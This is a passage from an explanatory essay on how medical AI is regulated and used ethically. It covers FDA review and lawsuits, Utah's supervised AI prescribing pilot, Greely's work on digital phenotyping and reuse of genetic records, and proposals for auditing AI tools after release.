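The FDA reviews a device at one point in time, but AI developers, unlike most hardware makers, often want to update their products afterward. Normally a significant change requires a new submission. Since 2022, federal law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. Under such a plan, the developer of the scan reader might retrain it on new scans, as long as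 it passed the agreed tests. Adapting it to look for a different disease would almost certainly need a new review.

### How FDA review affects injury suits

Under preemption, federal law can bar a lawsuit brought under state law. The federal device statute prevents states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them. The Supreme Court has said that a jury verdict can count as a state requirement, because a verdict against a manufacturer effectively means that it should have made the product differently.

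In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a pacemaker that had reached the market through the 510(k) route. The Court let her claims go ahead, largely because the FDA had checked only that the pacemaker was equivalent to an older device. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and the Court barred the patient's claims. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing an application for premarket approval, compared with the average of 20 hours it had given in *Lohr* for a 510(k) review.

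A patient can still sue over an approved device if the manufacturer broke an FDA requirement and state law provides a remedy. In the missed tumor case, the patient might show that the developer changed the program in a way its approved plan did not allow. The De Novo route is harder to predict because it often comes with special requirements for that type of device, and a manufacturer could argue that these override state law.

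Stricter review could therefore leave some patients worse off after an injury. If the AI scan reader had premarket approval, the patient would probably lose the product claim that Evans and Pasquale favor, but could still sue the radiologist and the hospital. Congress could avoid this by requiring stronger evidence for AI while stating that injury suits are still allowed.

### Whether medical AI needs more review

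The best argument for more review is that neither doctors nor patients can easily judge a program, so it may harm many patients before anyone notices a pattern in its errors. Greely's reasoning about lie detectors supports testing programs before use.

But the comparison with lie detectors is weaker when considering the harm from delay. Society had managed without brain-based lie detection, so it lost little by waiting. Keeping a good cancer detector off the market for two years could lead to preventable deaths. Greely was right that an ineffective product does only harm, but a regulator does not know in advance which unproven products are ineffective.

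Scott Gottlieb, who headed the FDA from 2017 to 2019 and later worked at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for lighter review. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025), he objected to the agency's 2022 guidance on decision support. He worried that companies that make electronic health records would hold back useful AI features to keep their software from being treated as a device. He favored exempting such tools from premarket review when they inform a doctor who still makes the decision.

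This is reasonable for a program that reminds a doctor about a drug interaction, since the doctor can look it up. It works less well for a program that combines hundreds of details from a patient's record into one recommendation, which the doctor may have no practical way to check. The FDA's 2026 revision nevertheless moved some way toward Gottlieb's position.

As commissioner, Gottlieb had also tried a different approach, a pilot program begun in 2017 to explore whether the FDA could evaluate a software company's overall quality and then review its individual products more lightly. This might have suited software that changes often, but a careful company can still make a bad product. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to make the approach work.

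23andMe's experience after 2013 offers evidence for both sides. The company stopped selling health reports in the United States, worked with the FDA, and began winning approvals in February 2015. Review delayed its tests but did not destroy the business. Yet Greely noted that in September 2019 it was still the only company with FDA approval to sell medical genetic tests directly to consumers, which suggests that few competitors thought the process was worth going through.

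The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, urged the FDA to identify what new legal powers it needed for AI. Congress has since asked the FDA whether it needs more authority to monitor AI devices in use. Others think existing law is flexible enough. The FDA can already exempt types of moderate-risk device from 510(k) review, and it has considered doing so for several kinds of AI used in radiology.

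### Utah's supervised prescriptions

Some people have suggested regulating generative AI more like a health care provider than a device. Utah is trying something similar with an AI that prescribes acne treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the pilot began on October 5 and lets software from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments.

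A physician must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. Physicians then review decisions afterward until the 500th prescription, and check a weekly sample from then on. Hospitals similarly give new doctors more independence over time.

However, even if physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as about 3%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill a patient at the wrong dose. State permission also does not determine whether the software is a device under federal law.

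Greely has not published a view on the Utah pilot. His proposed ban on unproven lie detectors made an exception for research, and the pilot's first stage is close to research because a doctor checks every prescription before it can do harm. The later stages would be harder to reconcile with his argument unless the early results showed the software was safe and effective.

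## When it is ethical to use AI on patients

A doctor can use an accurate program unethically, for example by monitoring patients without their consent. Greely has written about such problems mostly with co-authors, in papers on software that assesses mental health from phone data and on research that uses patients' records. An argument in these papers may have come from a co-author, though Greely put his name to it.

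### Judging mental health from a phone

*Data mining for health* (Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues, 2018) described the main ethical problems of digital phenotyping. Greely was the fourth of its five authors. Two others, Thomas Insel and Paul Dagum, were at Mindstrong Health, a company developing the technology.

An app or wearable device collects the data while people go about their day. It may record only how fast they type and scroll, or also where they go, what they search for and what they post. Machine learning software then turns the data into an estimate, such as the chance that a patient will relapse into depression. A doctor may have to use that estimate to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to admit the patient to a hospital, and some of those decisions will be wrong.

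The paper covers data protection, transparency, informed consent and accountability. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder lets her clinic track her typing for early signs of mania. She may not think of typing speed as medical information. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, would generally protect it at the clinic, but perhaps not if a consumer app collected it. An employer or insurer could then learn about her mental health from her typing data.

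She may also want to know how the software reached its conclusion. Martinez-Martin and colleagues thought developers should explain the general method, but that listing how much each item counted could mislead people because the software keeps changing as it learns. That concern is less convincing for FDA-regulated software, since developers can't freely make significant changes to it. Martinez-Martin and colleagues also noted that companies usually keep their algorithms secret.

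Consent is especially difficult because the patient agreed to the monitoring while she was well and may object to it once she is ill. The paper suggested telling patients that they can stop whenever they wish, and whether stopping would reduce their care or raise its cost. But mania might be the reason she wants to stop. The clinic could ask her in advance what to do in that case, though it would still have to choose between her earlier wish and her present one.

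The paper left most questions about accountability open, including whether an app should have to report a high risk of suicide as a clinician would, and who should act if the software is biased against some groups. It also raised the concern that a medical tool could be used to watch whole populations. People had already proposed using such tools to screen college students for depression and to decide who qualifies for life insurance.

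### What a panel of experts agreed on

For *Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications* (2021), Martinez-Martin, Greely and Cho then asked other experts what developers should do. They used the Delphi method, which lets experts reconsider their views between rounds. The panelists do not know who gave which answer, so well-known panelists should have less influence on the others.

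The researchers invited 28 people who had experience in computer science, mental health care, law or ethics, or who had lived with mental illness. They interviewed 24 and then ran two rounds of surveys, which 20 and 17 people completed. In the second survey, panelists rated whether each recommendation was necessary and whether it was feasible. The researchers called agreement strong at 80% and moderate at 70%.

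The final list has 24 recommendations. The panel strongly agreed on the need for 21 of them, but there was strong agreement on feasibility for only nine. Some of the main results were:

| Recommendation | Agreement that it is necessary | Agreement that it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly test the algorithm's accuracy | Strong | Strong |
| Keep reviewing the tool once it is in use, and report harm | Strong | Moderate |
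| Get consent before collecting personal data | Strong | Moderate |
| Let users refuse to share data with third parties | Strong | Moderate |
| Allow sharing of non-identifying raw data without consent | Strong | Strong |
| Recheck whether raw data could identify people | Moderate | Moderate |

The panelists disagreed more in their comments. One said raw data can never be truly non-identifying and that consent should be the norm. Another thought a trusted organization could analyze de-identified data without consent, provided it told the public what it was doing. Several objected that requiring continual review would be too burdensome. The panel wanted developers to be able to explain how their algorithms work, but one member said requiring this was not yet feasible.

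Martinez-Martin and colleagues acknowledged that panelists agreed most strongly on broad recommendations. This limits the practical value of their agreement, because a developer can accept that consent is necessary and still bury the consent information in a long form. The panel did ask for that information to be written at a sixth-grade reading level, which is specific enough to check. Only two panelists had lived with mental illness, so the study provides little evidence of what patients would accept.

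### Reusing patients' records

The panel's support for sharing non-identifying data without consent depends on whether such data stay anonymous. Greely and Jennifer Kulynych, a lawyer for the Johns Hopkins health system, argued in *Clinical genomics, big data, and electronic medical records* (2017) that genetic data do not. They had warned in a 2014 Slate article, *Every Patient a Subject*, that research on genetic data in medical records might be good for science but bad for privacy.

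Under HIPAA's rules, a hospital can treat a record as de-identified if it removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and does not actually know that someone could still identify the patient. The list includes zip codes and web addresses but does not mention DNA sequences. A hospital could therefore remove the listed identifiers and give the rest of the record, including the patient's whole genome, to anyone who asked. The recipient might then match the genome to one in a genealogy database, even if only a cousin had joined it, and learn whose record it was.

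Kulynych and Greely wanted regulators to stop letting hospitals call detailed genetic data de-identified. Even then, researchers could still get identifiable records without consent, because an ethics board can waive it when asking thousands of patients would be impractical. Kulynych and Greely wrote that boards almost always waive consent for large studies of records. Patients can ask who has received their data, but the privacy officer at Johns Hopkins estimated that fewer than ten a year did.

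The authors' first principle was to avoid surprises. They recommended that hospitals:

- publish a list of every study that receives patients' genetic data, with the researchers' contact details;
- tell patients about research when a doctor orders genetic sequencing;
- let patients record their preferences through the website where they see their test results; and
- require researchers to encrypt the data and promise not to identify anyone.

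They proposed these as voluntary standards because they thought regulation could not keep up with the science. They also admitted that agreeing to unknown future studies is not fully informed consent and that hospitals cannot apply a patient's wishes to data they have already given away.

Some bioethicists think patients have a duty to contribute their records to research, since they benefit from research on other people's records. Kulynych and Greely answered that even if such a duty exists, it does not require patients to take part without knowing. They also distinguished research from uses such as billing, which patients have to accept to get care. They cited a survey in which more than two-thirds of people who had given DNA for research did not want it sent to a federal database without their express consent.

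The paper does not discuss training AI models, so applying its arguments to training is an inference. The case for notice applies well. If a hospital gives a million old chest scans to the developer of a scan reader, it can easily name the company on its website, and patients may care that someone will profit from their scans. The privacy argument depends more on the type of data. A chest scan is harder to trace than a genome, but according to the paper, free software can reconstruct a face from a detailed head scan. Face recognition software had matched such reconstructions to the right photographs in nearly a third of comparisons.

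It is harder to give patients a choice about AI training than to notify them of it. A developer can delete a patient's scan, but a model already trained on it might need retraining to remove its influence. Refusals could also make a program less fair. If patients from one group opted out more often, perhaps because hospitals had treated them badly, the program would have fewer examples from that group and might work worse for them. That risk is a good reason to explain the research to those patients, but it does little to justify using their records without telling them.

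The rules have not moved toward the authors' position. In January 2017 the government exempted much research on HIPAA-covered records from its main rules on human research. Handler (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails*, reported that developers commonly use de-identified data, which HIPAA still does not cover.

Patients might also want to know when AI is used in their care. The 2018 paper comes closest to addressing this when it says that patients should learn how digital phenotyping data will affect medical decisions about them, including those about medication and hospitalization. Greely does not appear to have said whether a radiologist should tell a patient that a program helped read a scan.

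### Auditing a technology after its release

In a 2022 article he wrote alone, Greely argued that governments pay too little attention to new technologies before anyone tests them and after people start using them. He began with a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to control when nobody yet knows what is wrong with it, and by the time the problems are clear, powerful interests depend on it.

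Greely proposed a permanent group of at least ten experts to look for emerging technologies and report each year on perhaps five that needed attention. He estimated the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year. Separate groups would each audit one technology already in use. He named AI among five subjects he might choose for an audit.

Greely's example of successful scanning was a January 2015 meeting on human gene editing, which he attended. The participants opposed making babies from edited embryos until it was safe and society approved. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway in 2018. Greely still counted the meeting as a partial success because he thought it helped produce the nearly unanimous condemnation that followed.

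Greely described the plan as possibly just a thought experiment. He meant the audits to cover a technology's use around the world, not one hospital's software. But he suggested that each audit report have four parts, and these work well for a single program too. As an illustration, an audit of the scan reader might cover:

- **Changes:** which version the hospital is running, and whether the developer has updated it or the hospital has replaced its scanners.
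- **Use:** which patients' scans go through the program, and whether radiologists still read the whole scan or look only at the marked spots.
- **Benefits and risks:** how many cancers the program caught or missed, how many healthy patients had biopsies because of false alarms, and whether the results differ by age, sex or race.
- **Recommendations:** whether to keep the program, limit it to certain patients, ask for a correction or stop using it.

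The third part would be the hardest, because the hospital can count misses only by checking which patients later turned out to have cancer, and some will have gone elsewhere. Suppose it finds 100 patients with cancer, ten of them under 50, and the program missed three of those ten and seven of the other 90. The miss rate would be 30% for the younger patients and about 8% for the older ones. Yet if age made no difference, chance alone would produce at least three misses in the younger group about 6% of the time. One hospital might need years of data to be sure the difference was real.

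Handler's article describes a 2025 report from a *JAMA* meeting of more than 60 experts, including Mello. In the report, the former FDA commissioner Robert Califf said no American health system could yet validate an algorithm once it was in use. The experts called for a national network, modeled on the FDA's system for monitoring drug safety, to study how AI performs in different populations. Such a network could answer the question about younger patients much sooner by combining results from many hospitals.

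Handler also reported that hospitals and developers have little incentive to evaluate their tools rigorously or share the results. A hospital may even have a reason not to evaluate a tool, because evidence that it kept using a poor one could help a patient sue it. Greely wanted auditors to be independent and to avoid money from for-profit companies. He did not explain how they would get data from hospitals that preferred not to share it.

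### What an audit could miss

An audit that compares predictions with outcomes can miss some kinds of bias. In a 2018 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Danton Char, Nigam Shah and David Magnus of Stanford gave the example of patients with severe brain injuries. If doctors usually withdraw care from such patients, a program trained on their records may predict that these injuries are always fatal. Doctors who trust the program will withdraw care, and its predictions will look accurate. To detect the bias, auditors would have to check what happened to similar patients whose doctors kept treating them.

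Char and his colleagues also warned about conflicts of interest. A company could design software to recommend drugs or tests it profits from, without the doctor knowing. A hospital might favor software that raises its quality scores without improving care. Auditors would need to know what the developer had designed the software to achieve and who was paying for it, because disclosing the training data would not reveal either problem.

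Their concern about bias was well founded. The Delphi paper cites a 2021 review of 130 medical AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved. Only 17 of the submissions reported results for different demographic groups. A hospital buying one of the other 113 devices could not tell from the submission whether the device worked equally well for all patients.

Accurate and fair software can create problems as well. In *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), an essay for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argued that good predictions can make people feel obliged to act on them. A healthy person who learns of a high risk may feel irresponsible for refusing more tests, and a doctor may feel negligent for not ordering them. This pressure can be justified if early treatment would save the patient's life, but it is harder to justify when nobody has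 shown that acting on the prediction helps. An audit that counted every extra test as a benefit would overlook this problem.

De Melo-Martín also doubted that keeping a human "in the loop" preserves a doctor's independence. A doctor who rejects the software's advice may have to explain why, while one who follows it usually does not. In the mock-juror experiment, jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged something the radiologist missed, which suggests that the pressure to follow the software is real. A hospital could reduce it by asking doctors to record their own opinion before they see the software's.

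Greely does not appear to have said on his own whether AI should replace clinicians. In a joint Delphi paper, he and his co-authors note that AI might take over some of a therapist's work, and that doctors and patients might trust a device's findings more than a patient's own account. They said the effect on the relationship between patients and therapists still needed research, and the panel made no recommendation about it.
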